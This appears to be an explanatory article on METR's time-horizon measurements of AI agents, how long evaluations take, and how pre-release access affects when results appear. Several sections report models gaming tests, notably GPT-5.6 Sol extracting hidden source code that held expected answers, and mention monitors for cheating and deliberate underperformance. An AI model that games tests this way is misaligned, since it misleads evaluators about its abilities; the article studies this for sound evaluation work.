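# Pre-release access to AI models and the timeliness of independent time-horizon measurements

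## What is a time-horizon series, and which dates matter in it?

A time horizon measures how much an AI system can do on its own, expressed as a length of human working time. METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a nonprofit research group in Berkeley, California, introduced the measure in 2025. Its main version, the 50% time horizon, is the length of task, in human expert working time, that an AI agent has an even chance of completing. An agent is a language model together with a scaffold, the software that gives the model tools and runs it step by step. METR plots the horizon of each model it has measured against that model's release date, and the resulting series is now routinely cited in arguments about the pace of AI. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, note that the New York Times has compared the curve to Moore's law and that the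 chart helped start the campaign for slowing AI development.

Many readers watch the series for signs that AI progress is speeding up. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), who introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, thought it likely that AI would take over a substantial part of AI research once the horizon reached tens of hours, and that progress would then quicken. By November 2026 the best models had reached that range. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, relays a figure of about one human working week. Whether anyone would see a speed-up promptly depends on how METR produces the data points and on several dates that the chart does not show.

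### From human hours to a horizon

Time-horizon measurements start with how long people take to complete tasks. METR keeps a suite of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, each with written instructions and a program that scores the result. Examples include identifying which of four files is a shell script (three seconds), writing a script that converts data from one format to another (56 minutes), and making a financial testing tool run thirty times faster (eight hours). METR pays professionals, with about five years of relevant experience on average, to make timed attempts at the tasks. It then takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which suits times that vary by multiples. If two successful attempts take one hour and four hours, the task counts as two hours long.

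Timing humans is expensive, and the chart is based on less data than it appears to be. Nguyen and Fithian count 228 tasks in the suite that METR used in early 2026, typically with about four human attempts each. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no usable human time and used a value from an expert instead.

The times also have opposite biases. Leaving out failed attempts makes tasks look shorter, especially long ones, where often fewer than half of the attempts succeed. But the people METR hires start each task without prior context, which makes tasks look longer. When Kwa and colleagues gave contractors a few real issues from METR's own code, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. A "two-hour task" is therefore closer to two hours of work for a new hire or a freelancer than for someone who knows the project.

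METR next runs the AI agent several times on each task and marks every run as a success or a failure. Success becomes rarer as tasks get longer, and METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that falls from near 1 to near 0, to that decline:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β (log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here p is the probability of success, t is the human time for the task, h is the agent's 50% time horizon, and β sets how steeply p falls as t increases. The fitting procedure finds the h and β that best match the recorded successes and failures, giving less weight to each task in a large family of similar ones. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and p is one half, so the curve crosses 50% at h.

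For a hypothetical agent with h = 120 minutes and β = 0.7, the formula gives a 50% chance of success on a two-hour task, 33% on a four-hour task and 20% on an eight-hour task. The chance rises to 67% on a one-hour task and 80% on a half-hour task. The agent's 80% time horizon is therefore about 30 minutes, a quarter of its 50% horizon. Kwa and colleagues found a similar gap in real models, whose 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons.

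METR's live results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, addresses two common misreadings. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a two-hour horizon does not mean that the agent works for two hours. Success rates also vary among tasks of similar length, so an agent with that horizon doesn't have an even chance on every two-hour task. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks of roughly that length it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

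### Doubling time and acceleration

The doubling time is the time in which the time horizon of the best models doubles. To estimate it, METR takes the logarithm of each horizon and fits a straight line against release date:

log₂ h = a + d / D

where d is the release date, D is the doubling time and a is a constant. Suppose the best horizon is one hour in January and D is four months. It will be two hours in May, four in September and eight the next January. The gain in hours gets bigger each time, which can feel like acceleration, but the pace has not changed. On a chart with a logarithmic vertical axis those doublings are equal steps and the points lie on a straight line. Acceleration, in the sense used from here on, means that D gets shorter and the line bends upward.

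A single model far above the line is weaker evidence of faster growth than it looks, because it may reflect a one-time jump after which the old slope resumes. A change in slope affects forecasts much more than a one-time jump does. Kwa and colleagues started from OpenAI's o1, with a horizon of 39 minutes and a doubling time of 218 days, which puts a one-month horizon (167 working hours) about 4.8 years after o1's release. That date would be 0.6 years later if o1's true horizon were half as long, and 4.8 years later if the doubling time were instead twice as long.

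The series can also be more trustworthy than any single point in it, because an error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor moves the whole line up or down without changing its slope. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis with the uncertainty in the human times included. Doubling times moved by less than 10% in every variation, while counting the failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. But ErnestScribbler points out that if METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, the error would grow with task length and could distort the slope as well.

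Individual horizon estimates have become very uncertain at the top of the range, where the suite has few tasks. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) reports an estimate of about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours.

Part of the trend line can also be steep because the tasks there are similar in difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian found that between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks are hardly any harder for AI systems. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains and cover the same distance on the chart. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth itself.

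### The published trend

METR's estimate of the time-horizon doubling time has shortened twice. The 2025 paper put it at about seven months for models released from 2019 to early 2025. In January 2026 METR moved to a larger task suite, Time Horizon 1.1, and the LessWrong post *METR have released Time Horizons 1.1* gives the new doubling time as 131 days, or about 4.3 months, for models since 2023. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's update of 20 November 2026, lowered the estimate to about 3.6 months, according to Faisal, who cites The Information.

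Comparing the three numbers directly overstates what they show, because both the models and the tasks changed. Other accounts of the same data help separate the two effects. Poleg's *The Task Horizon* quotes METR's fitted values from a results file that runs to April 2026, and the commentary *METR Time Horizons* gives the trend for 2025 models only.

| Models covered | Task suite | Doubling time | Growth per year | Source |
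|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to early 2025 | Original | 207 days (6.8 months) | 3.4× | Kwa and colleagues |
| Since 2023 | Original | 165 days (5.4 months) | 4.6× | *METR have released Time Horizons 1.1* |
| Since 2023 | Time Horizon 1.1 | 131 days (4.3 months) | 6.9× | *METR have released Time Horizons 1.1* |
| All, to April 2026 | Time Horizon 1.1 | 188 days (6.2 months) | 3.8× | Poleg |
| Since 2023, to April 2026 | Time Horizon 1.1 | 129 days (4.2 months) | 7.1× | Poleg |
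| 2025 only | Time Horizon 1.1 | about 3 months | 16× | *METR Time Horizons* |
| Recent models, including GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 update | about 3.6 months | 10× | Faisal |

(The growth rates are conversions of the doubling times.)

For models since 2023, the change of task suite alone cut the doubling time from 165 days to 131. The November update changed the suite again, adding much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The drop from 4.3 months to 3.6 is therefore poor evidence of acceleration during 2026. Poleg's figures are better evidence of an earlier speed-up because they use the same suite throughout. They show a doubling time of 188 days over the whole series and 129 days since 2023. The 2025-only doubling time is shorter still, but it is based on fewer models.

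### Five dates for one model

Kwa and colleagues plot each model's measured time horizon at the date its developer first announced the model publicly, not the date METR tested it. The two dates can be years apart, especially for the oldest models. GPT-2 is plotted at 2019 with a horizon of two seconds, although METR did not publish the method until 2025. By then OpenAI no longer offered the original GPT-3, so METR tested a later substitute and plotted the result at GPT-3's release date.

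Nobody expects promptness from a historical reconstruction. The same convention applies to new models, however, and there it hides delays that matter. An invented model, A, has these dates:

| Event | Date for Model A |
|---|---|
| Staff at the company first use the model | 1 February |
| The outside evaluator begins its test | 20 March |
| The company releases the model to the public | 10 April |
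| The evaluator publishes the time horizon | 25 May |
| Position of the point on the chart | 10 April |

An evaluator can test a model before or after its release. Here the test begins before release, so the developer must let an outsider use the model before launch (pre-release access). Starting early does not guarantee an early result, because a measurement takes at least a week or two and often longer. METR also publishes an estimate only once the model is public and METR is confident in the number.

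The publication lag is the number of days between a model's public release and the publication of its time horizon. The internal lead is the number of days between the model's first use inside its company and its public release. For Model A, the lag is 45 days and the lead is 68 days, so the public learned Model A's time horizon 113 days after the company's staff began to use it. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, that is long enough for the best horizon to double.

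None of this is visible on the finished chart. Suppose the same company releases Model B on 15 June and Model C on 20 August, and the evaluator publishes their horizons on 10 September and 1 October. On 1 September, the newest point on the chart is still Model A, which is nearly five months old. By 2 October, the chart has three points spaced 66 days apart, the last only six weeks old, and it looks as if the evaluator kept pace all summer. If progress sped up with Model B, the change will appear in June on the October chart, even though nobody relying on the series could have known of it before September. Working out what readers knew at the time requires the publication dates, which METR records in a log of updates beneath its chart.

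The detection delay is the time between a real change in the pace of progress and the date the published series shows it. It is a property of the whole series and is usually longer than the publication lag of any one model. If the change begins with models that only a company's own staff can use, the delay includes the internal lead, followed by the publication lag. Even after both have passed, one measured model is rarely enough to show the change, because a new, steeper trend line starts from the same point as the old one and takes time to separate from it.

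The speed-up in the table above became clear gradually. Kwa and colleagues noted that OpenAI's o3 was well above the long-run trend and that the trend in 2024 and early 2025 might be faster, but they had little confidence in this because they had only seven frontier models from that period. In August 2025, ryan_greenblatt's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* put the doubling time at around 135 days for that year, compared with 185 in 2024 and 210 historically, and judged progress to be perhaps 50% faster than before. In January 2026, METR published its own doubling time of 4.3 months for models going back to 2023.

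## What does one measurement require, and how long does it take?

The measurement accounts for part of every publication lag. METR says the roughly 1,000 test runs behind one time horizon should in theory take about a day, but the whole process typically takes at least one to two weeks. Most of the extra time is spent getting the model to work properly before the runs and working out afterwards which results are real.

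### From access to a finished estimate

An evaluation starts with a working connection to the model. If anyone can download the model, METR needs a hosting company that runs it correctly and keeps no copy of the data, because METR's tasks are private. A model that is not yet public takes more work, because METR has to set up access controls and debug an interface that may behave in unfamiliar ways.

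Secrecy adds to the work. METR (2026) gives each non-public model an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", and makes a secret copy of its agent and analysis code for each evaluation. Only the researchers on that evaluation can prompt the model or read its output, so METR can't assign a backlog of transcripts to whoever is free.

The next step is elicitation, which means finding the tools, prompts and settings that bring out a model's abilities. METR tries the model on a small development set of tasks, fixes failures unrelated to ability, and chooses a scaffold. The scaffold may be a simple one such as ReAct, in which the model alternates between reasoning and using a tool, or a developer's own product, such as Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex. METR keeps the development tasks separate from the test tasks because, if it tuned the agent on the tasks it later scored, it would pick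 settings that happened to suit those tasks, and the measured horizon would be too high.

The choice of scaffold can change the result a great deal. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, the estimated horizon was 2 hours 42 minutes with METR's usual scaffold and less than an hour with OpenAI's own Codex scaffold. The comparison is rough because METR could not run both scaffolds on the same tasks. METR suspects that Codex suits a different style of work than METR's tasks require.

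METR then launches six independent runs on each test task (Kwa and colleagues used eight in 2025). In each run, the agent works in its own environment until it submits an answer or reaches a limit on text or time. Six runs on each of the 228 tasks that Nguyen and Fithian count would make 1,368 runs, so METR's figure of 1,000 is approximate.

METR often has to restart runs because its infrastructure breaks or a task needs fixing. Sometimes the problem is in the model. Eight days into the test of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, OpenAI told METR that a bug might have affected the snapshot (saved version) of the model it was using, and that METR should ideally rerun its tests. METR collected its main results after that and sent OpenAI a preliminary report two days later, so the runs can evidently be quick once everything else is in place.

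After the runs, METR checks whether agents cheated by exploiting a bug or breaking a task's rules instead of solving it. Language models and keyword searches flag suspicious runs, and several people then review them. In the GPT-5.1-Codex-Max test, an automated monitor flagged 27 of 385 runs, and METR's staff judged that 14 of them involved cheating. Marking those 14 as failures lowered the horizon from about 3 hours 48 minutes to about 2 hours 45 minutes. Human review matters because the monitor was wrong about nearly half of the runs it flagged, and reclassifying just 4% of all runs changed the horizon by more than a quarter.

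Review can also find the opposite problem, where a capable agent fails because a task is broken. METR found seven faulty tasks this way, and excluding them raised the horizon from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 28 minutes. METR kept the lower figure as its main result because it had looked for faults only in failed runs, and correcting only those faults will almost always raise the estimate.

Cheating has since become a much bigger problem. In its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had tested with its ReAct scaffold. On one task the model extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer. The horizon depended almost entirely on how METR counted such runs:

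| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | more than 270 hours | none given |

METR did not regard any of these numbers as a robust measurement.

The last step, fitting the curve, needs little computing, but the result depends on choices that somebody has to check. In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its regularization, a penalty that keeps the fitted values from becoming extreme. According to METR (2026), the correction lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20% and those of earlier models by less, so the mistake had made the trend look slightly too steep. METR also warns there that results become more sensitive to such choices as models fail fewer tasks.

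METR does not publish how the one to two weeks divide among these steps, but the order of the work explains most of the gap. The runs can happen in parallel, so a thousand of them need not take much longer than the slowest one. The other steps must happen in sequence. METR has to choose a scaffold before it launches the runs, and it can review transcripts only after the runs have produced them. If the review finds a fault, METR may have to redo runs.

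### Tokens, computers and who supplies them

Language models process text in tokens, which average about three quarters of an English word. Agents use many tokens because the model typically rereads much of its earlier work at each step. METR therefore sets a token budget, which limits how much text a model may read and write in one attempt at a task. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max the budget was 32 million tokens, the highest METR had used at the time. The model's interface could not return several alternative answers to one request, so the scaffold used more tokens per action than usual. Increasing the budget beyond about 5 million tokens helped only modestly.

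METR has not published the total number of tokens or the cost of a time-horizon evaluation, but the token budget allows a rough estimate. If 1,000 runs each used the full 32 million tokens, the total would be 32 billion tokens, which would cost $32,000 at an assumed price of $1 per million. If the runs averaged 5 million tokens, the total would be 5 billion and the cost $5,000. Actual prices vary widely, and runs on short tasks end long before they reach the budget.

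METR does not accept funding from AI companies, but it uses "significant free tokens" that they provide. In March 2026, attackers stole a key to METR's account for public models and over three weeks used about $600,000 in credits that the developer had granted for free (METR, 2026). That figure is not the cost of an evaluation. But METR failed to notice the theft partly because its staff were used to running evaluations that consume large volumes of tokens, so its normal use is probably heavy too.

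The tasks also need their own computers. Each run takes place in a separate environment, and some machine-learning tasks involve training a model or writing code for a graphics processor.

Free tokens remove the cost, but the developer still controls how fast METR can use them through a rate limit, which caps the number of tokens per minute. To use 5 billion tokens in one day, METR would need about 3.5 million a minute. With a limit of 500,000 a minute, the same runs would take a week. If the agents wait, the result is late but still correct. The score falls if the time limit runs out while they wait, or if an error message ends a run and nobody restarts it. According to METR, strange rate-limit errors are routine when it tests models before release, and many of them do not reflect heavy use.

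A token budget that is too small lowers the score more directly. METR's analysis of token use counts unfinished runs as failures, and the runs most likely to be unfinished are those on long tasks. An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose a suite has equal numbers of tasks at seven lengths, from 15 minutes to 16 hours, each twice as long as the one before. A tight budget stops half of the runs that would have succeeded on tasks of four hours or more. Fitting METR's curve to the results for two agents (both with β = 0.7) gives:

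| Agent | True horizon | Measured horizon | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker | 2 hours | 1 hour 34 minutes | about 20% |
| Stronger | 8 hours | 3 hours 47 minutes | more than 50% |

The stronger agent loses more because its horizon depends on the long tasks. If the two models came out seven months apart, the true doubling time would be 3.5 months, but the measured one would be 5.5 months. A budget that stays fixed while models improve can therefore hide acceleration. After each set of runs, METR checks whether the model had enough tokens. If it did not, new runs are needed.

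### What to cut when time is short

The access window is the period during which a developer lets an evaluator use a model. When it is shorter than the full measurement process, the evaluator has to cut part of that process, and each cut causes a different error.

| What the evaluator cuts | Effect on the estimated horizon |
|---|---|
| Elicitation | Too low |
| Tokens or time per run | Too low, especially for strong models |
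| Repeat runs | Slightly less precise |
| Long tasks | Much less precise, especially at the upper end |
| Search for cheating | Too high |
| Search for broken tasks | Too low |

Poor elicitation lowers the estimate because a bad setup can make a capable model fail but will rarely make an incapable one succeed.

Repeat runs are the cheapest thing to give up. Running a task again reduces the luck in that task's result, but it does nothing about the bigger source of error, which is that some tasks happen to suit the model and others do not. GPT-5's even three-way split between constant success, constant failure and mixed results, on tasks close to its horizon, gives a sense of the proportions. If the mixed tasks are coin flips, the variance that each task contributes to the average success rate is proportional to

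1/6 + 1/(12k)

where k is the number of runs per task. The first term comes from differences between tasks and the second from luck. Going from six runs to two saves two thirds of the tokens and widens the error by only about 7%. Even a single run per task widens it by only 18%. Halving the number of tasks, by contrast, would widen it by 41%. The calculation leaves out one benefit of repeat runs, which is that they make broken tasks and cheating easier to spot.

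Long tasks are the most informative ones for a strong model, but they are also the most tempting to drop because they take the longest and use the most tokens. If the model succeeds at nearly all the tasks that remain, the data put almost no upper limit on its time horizon. This nearly happened in the GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation. METR discarded the runs with cheating, which left it with no data for several informative long tasks, and the top of the confidence interval rose to 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work.

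Review requires only the transcripts, so METR can finish it after its access to the model ends. By then, however, METR can no longer repeat a run that broke or ran out of tokens, so it has to count the run as a failure or discard it.

The size and direction of the error in a rushed estimate depend on the model. If a model rarely cheats, most shortcuts lead to an underestimate. For GPT-5.6 Sol, counting the cheating runs as successes would have raised the estimated horizon more than twentyfold, a much larger error than any other in the table.

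An evaluator can also answer a narrower question instead of estimating a time horizon. Before Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) judged the model "a substantial step above" its predecessor Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable results. METR based this judgment mainly on one task, the Budget NanoGPT Speedrun, together with a questionnaire and an interview with a researcher at Anthropic. Such evidence can rank two models, but it does not provide a time horizon to plot.

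### What makes the process faster, and what slows it down

Software now handles much of the routine work. METR's *Hawk* is a platform for running evaluations on cloud computers, and it works with Inspect, an evaluation framework from the UK AI Security Institute. Hawk creates an isolated environment for the runs, manages the keys to the models, and collects logs and results in a database that researchers can browse. It can also automatically scan finished transcripts for signs of cheating, among other things.

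Researchers list tasks, agents and models in a single file, and Hawk runs every combination, according to METR's *Running Evaluations*. To compare three scaffolds on 20 development tasks, a researcher can start all 60 combinations with one command. This helps most with elicitation and restarts, where METR would otherwise have to set up similar runs repeatedly.

METR has released Hawk as open-source software, so other evaluators do not need to build such a system themselves. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) for March to June notes that at least one government unit uses it. However, other evaluators cannot reproduce METR's time horizons with Hawk, because METR keeps most of its tasks private. Kwa and colleagues explain that METR does this so that developers do not train models on the tasks.

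METR's *Progress Report* (2026) for December to February describes improvements to the monitors that catch cheating and deliberate underperformance. Better monitors save review time by reducing the number of transcripts that people must read, but people still make the final decision on each flagged run. Even with Hawk, someone also has to decide whether a scaffold suits a model and whether a failed task was fair.

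The measurements are also getting more demanding. The same progress report described the Time Horizon 1.1 suite as nearly saturated, which means METR needs longer tasks, and these take more tokens and time to run. Some of the newer tests have no automatic score. Newsroom America reports that in one test from the November 2026 update, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers scored them by hand and found none useful. More computing power would not have made that scoring faster.

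## What access have evaluators had before launch, and what could they measure with it?

METR needs at least one to two weeks to measure a time horizon, and the access windows on record are about as long. OpenAI gave METR a week with GPT-4.5 in 2025, and Anthropic gave it ten business days with Claude Opus 5.5 in 2026. Short windows weakened several early tests, but more recent tests have mostly faced other obstacles. In 2026 METR tested at least six models before release, sometimes with very good access, and got no time horizon firmer than "at least 16 hours".

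METR keeps a dated list of its evaluation reports, which had 15 entries by 20 November 2026. It marks 12 of them as partnerships with the developer, either OpenAI or Anthropic. The other three cover Chinese models from DeepSeek and Qwen, which METR tested without the companies' involvement. Some partnership reports came out after launch. The report on OpenAI's GPT-4o was published in August 2024, almost three months after the model's release, and the one on the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet four months after release.

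Developers decide what kind of access evaluators get, as well as how long it lasts. Evaluators usually work through an API, which lets them send text to the model and receive its answers while the model stays on the developer's computers. The version they test may be weaker than the one later released to the public. If METR cannot read the model's reasoning, it has more trouble telling whether a failure is genuine or deliberate. If the model's safeguards make it refuse some tasks, those refusals can look like inability. The developer also decides how much to tell METR about the model's training and its scores on other tests.

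### Early tests that ran out of time

In March 2023, METR was still a team inside the nonprofit Alignment Research Center. OpenAI and Anthropic let the team test early versions of GPT-4 and Claude. The time-horizon measure did not exist yet, and the team asked the narrower question of whether the models could copy themselves to new computers and gather resources without human help. It concluded that they could not. But it did not have the version of GPT-4 that OpenAI later released, and it could not fine-tune the model, which means training it further on the tasks.

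That conclusion was an upper bound, a claim that a model's abilities do not exceed some level. Upper bounds are harder to establish than lower bounds because, when a model fails a task, the evaluator may just have set the model up badly.

METR ran into this problem in September 2024 with OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini, early examples of models trained to reason at length before they answer. On METR's tests of autonomy and AI research, neither model did better than the best public model it had already evaluated, but METR "could not confidently upper-bound their capabilities". It apparently had about ten days, during which a few changes to the scaffold improved the results substantially. Many of the remaining failures looked fixable, so METR could not tell how much higher the scores would have gone. This is a serious weakness in a test meant to warn when a model crosses a threshold, because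 the warning may come only after weeks of elicitation.

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut safety testing from months to days. It said testers had six months with GPT-4, while some had less than a week with OpenAI's upcoming models. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made its process more efficient. The report is consistent with METR's experience that February, when it received GPT-4.5 one week before release and tested an earlier snapshot than the public got.

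OpenAI launched o3 and o4-mini that April. TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time* quotes METR as saying it tested them "in a relatively short time", and only with simple scaffolds. METR expected that more elicitation would raise the scores. It also wrote that testing a model's capabilities before deployment is not enough alone to manage the risks.

Even so, METR measured a time horizon of about 1 hour 32 minutes for o3 and published it on the day of release. A METR researcher explained in the discussion of *METR's preliminary evaluation of o3 and o4-mini* that this required extra runs. METR had recently updated its main set of tasks, so it ran the new models on both the updated and original versions. Only the results on the original tasks were comparable with the existing trend line. The researcher doubted that the limit of 2 million tokens per attempt had held the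 models back, because earlier agents had stopped improving well before reaching it.

The o3 result is therefore a real measurement, but it is probably somewhat too low. One such underestimate has little effect on the trend. If access windows shrink while models get harder to set up, however, the resulting underestimates could hide acceleration, as a fixed token budget can.

### GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max

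METR's two most complete pre-release measurements date from the second half of 2025. METR published the first, a time horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5, around the model's release on 7 August. OpenAI gave METR more information than before. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), an automated review of GPT-5's reasoning caught many cases of cheating and helped METR judge that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose. OpenAI also answered a new "assurance checklist", which made METR more confident that its results were not misleading.

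OpenAI gave similar assurances for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November. It told METR that nobody had artificially suppressed the relevant abilities, that training had put no direct pressure on the model to hide misaligned reasoning, and that METR had received any technique or internal tool known to improve performance drastically. METR did not verify these statements and assumed they were true for its assessment. An outsider with API access would struggle to check them. If OpenAI had a much better scaffold that it did not share, METR's results would be too low but would look normal.

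Eight days into METR's pre-release access to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, OpenAI warned of a possible bug, but METR still had enough time to collect its main results. It ran 170 tasks, including 90 of the 189 in its main collection of software tasks. METR estimated the model's time horizon at 2 hours 42 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes.

That interval is wide, but the comparison with GPT-5 is less uncertain because much of the error comes from the choice of tasks, which affects both models in the same way. METR could therefore be fairly confident that the new model was a modest improvement on GPT-5, even though it was unsure of either model's horizon in hours.

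The estimate fell between the predictions of a seven-month doubling time and a four-month one, and was statistically compatible with both. Good access to one model had produced a sound measurement, but that measurement was not enough to determine which rate the trend was following.

METR then used the past trend to estimate how capable OpenAI's models might become over the next six months. Its worst case was a time horizon of 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026, and it thought most reasonable calculations would stay below 20 hours. The forecast assumed no break in the trend, such as an algorithmic breakthrough or an unusually large increase in computing power. By March 2026, METR was testing an Anthropic model whose time horizon it put at 16 hours or more. This doesn't refute the forecast, which covered only OpenAI, but it shows that access to one company's model reveals little about its competitors'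 models.

### Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Mythos 5

The Anthropic model was an early snapshot of Claude Mythos Preview, which METR tested during a limited window in March 2026. METR estimated a time horizon of at least 16 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. The upper bound is more than six times the lower bound, which corresponds to nearly ten months of progress at a doubling time of 3.6 months.

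METR gives only a minimum because the model had reached the suite ceiling, the task length above which a suite has too few hard tasks for a reliable estimate. When METR added the model to its chart on 8 May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current suite.

METR had estimated the longest time horizon its task suite could measure months earlier, in its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It did this by calculating the horizon of a hypothetical agent that matched the best agent METR had tested on each task. The result was about 10 hours, or about 15.5 hours without seven tasks that METR considered faulty. METR noted that this was too generous because it picked the luckiest agent for every task. METR enlarged the suite in January 2026, and two months later an actual model reached the limit of what the enlarged suite could measure.

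The snapshot adds a separate uncertainty, which is why METR labels the point on its chart "early". The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, also reviewed an early version of Mythos Preview and later found a substantial gap between that version's abilities and those of the final one, according to *Cyber Lack of Security and AI Governance*. METR may have had a different snapshot from UK AISI's, but if it was similarly weak, the published horizon understates the released model's for a reason unrelated to the tasks.

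For the next model, Claude Mythos 5, METR did not attempt a full time-horizon measurement. METR (2026) reported in June that it had run the model through an API on 38 of its hardest software tasks, hoping for a quick upper bound. Mythos 5 generally did better than the early snapshot of Mythos Preview and solved some tasks that no public model had solved. But it occasionally misread subtle instructions on difficult tasks, and in a more open-ended research task it made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on.

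These failures were not enough for an upper bound. METR wrote that it would need more hard tasks, ready for use, to get one from testing alone. An illustrative calculation with METR's curve shows why. Suppose that the longest tasks in a suite take people 16 hours, and that β, the steepness of the curve, is 0.7:

| True 50% time horizon | Chance of success on a 16-hour task | Expected successes on ten such tasks |
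|---|---|---|
| 16 hours | 50% | 5.0 |
| 32 hours | 67% | 6.7 |
| 64 hours | 80% | 8.0 |
| 128 hours | 89% | 8.9 |

The strongest agent has twice the time horizon of the second strongest, but on average it would complete less than one more task out of ten. Luck alone typically changes the number of successes by about one. Distinguishing a 64-hour agent from a 128-hour one with reasonable confidence would take about 80 tasks of this length. Timing one person on each would take 1,280 hours of expert work, and METR usually has several people attempt a task.

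Another month with the model would therefore have helped only if METR had used the month to build and time new tasks. METR did want more time with Mythos 5, more evaluations and more information from Anthropic so that it could judge the model more confidently. Its provisional view was that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, and that the results were consistent with a model roughly on trend. A small amount of additional evidence from Anthropic supported that view.

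### GPT-5.6 Sol

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which METR reported on in June 2026, is the clearest case where good access did not lead to a usable measurement. METR had the final snapshot, so the public would not get a stronger version than the one it tested. It also had a "railfree" version, apparently one without the usual safeguards, and could read the model's raw reasoning. OpenAI supplied a guide for outside evaluators on setting up its Codex scaffold. This addressed a problem METR had with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, when Codex gave much worse results than METR's own scaffold. OpenAI also updated its answers to a METR questionnaire about the model.

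METR began a full evaluation on its Time Horizon 1.1 suite. The estimate ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270 hours, depending on how METR counted the runs in which the model cheated.

When a model cheats on a run, evaluators can't tell from that run whether it could have done the task honestly. Counting the run as a failure may understate the model's ability, while counting it as a success almost certainly overstates it. The choice matters little when few runs involve cheating. It changed GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's time horizon by about half a doubling, but changed Sol's by more than four and a half doublings, equivalent to about 16 months of progress at a doubling time of 3.6 months.

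METR believes that the prompts in its scaffold and the exact wording of its instructions can also affect how often a model cheats. Clearer rules might have led to fewer attempts that involved cheating and a narrower range. But changing the instructions for one model would have made its score harder to compare with those of earlier models, and METR would have had to repeat its runs.

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* noted that OpenAI had not yet deployed Sol when METR published its findings. If METR had obtained a reliable time horizon, the public would have seen it before the model was released. Transformer compared the result to bathroom scales that read 130 pounds barefoot and over 3,000 pounds with boots on. It placed the low end of Sol's result roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos.

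METR did not trust its own measurement of Sol, so it based its conclusion about risk on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. It judged that Sol was not significantly ahead of the best existing models at software and research tasks and would not make fully automated AI research possible.

The second of those grounds is a problem for anyone hoping to detect acceleration. An evaluator who assumes that a new model is close to the trend because earlier models were will assume the same of the first model to break from it. METR's judgment of Sol was reasonable, because the benchmark scores supported it and sudden breaks are rare. But those scores came from the developer, so the evidence that could have revealed a break was not independent.

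### Ten business days and a few tasks

In autumn 2026, METR evaluated three more Anthropic models before release, under an unpaid agreement that let Anthropic review and edit the summaries. METR assessed how much the models could speed up AI research and development (AI R&D) and did not aim to place them on the time-horizon chart.

For Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied mainly on information from Anthropic. The company provided scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire, and an interview with a member of the team that tracks AI R&D at the company. METR also had API access with visible reasoning for ten business days, and ran a few of its own tests to complement Anthropic's evidence. In one of them, Sunlight, an agent carries out open-ended research and writes a report on it.

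The 212 scores were far more data than METR could have collected itself in two weeks, and they covered a broader range of abilities. But a company that chooses and runs the benchmarks also controls the elicitation. METR's own tests provide a partial check, since a large conflict between the two sets of results would at least need explaining.

Claude Opus 5.5 came next. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), published with the model on 22 September, names METR and Frontier Design as outside evaluators that tested it before release. METR again had API access over ten business days, and this time used five tasks (METR, 2026). These included the Budget NanoGPT Speedrun (a restricted version of a public competition to train a small language model as quickly as possible) and a test of conceptual reasoning built from arguments that people had rated.

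METR set out to assess whether using Opus 5.5 would now dramatically accelerate AI R&D at Anthropic, and whether AI had already dramatically accelerated the company's research while it was developing the model. Testing Opus 5.5 through an API provides some evidence on the first question but almost none on the second, which concerns how Anthropic's staff worked in earlier months. METR said it did not check whether Anthropic had complied with any threshold in its own policies or assess whether the model was aligned.

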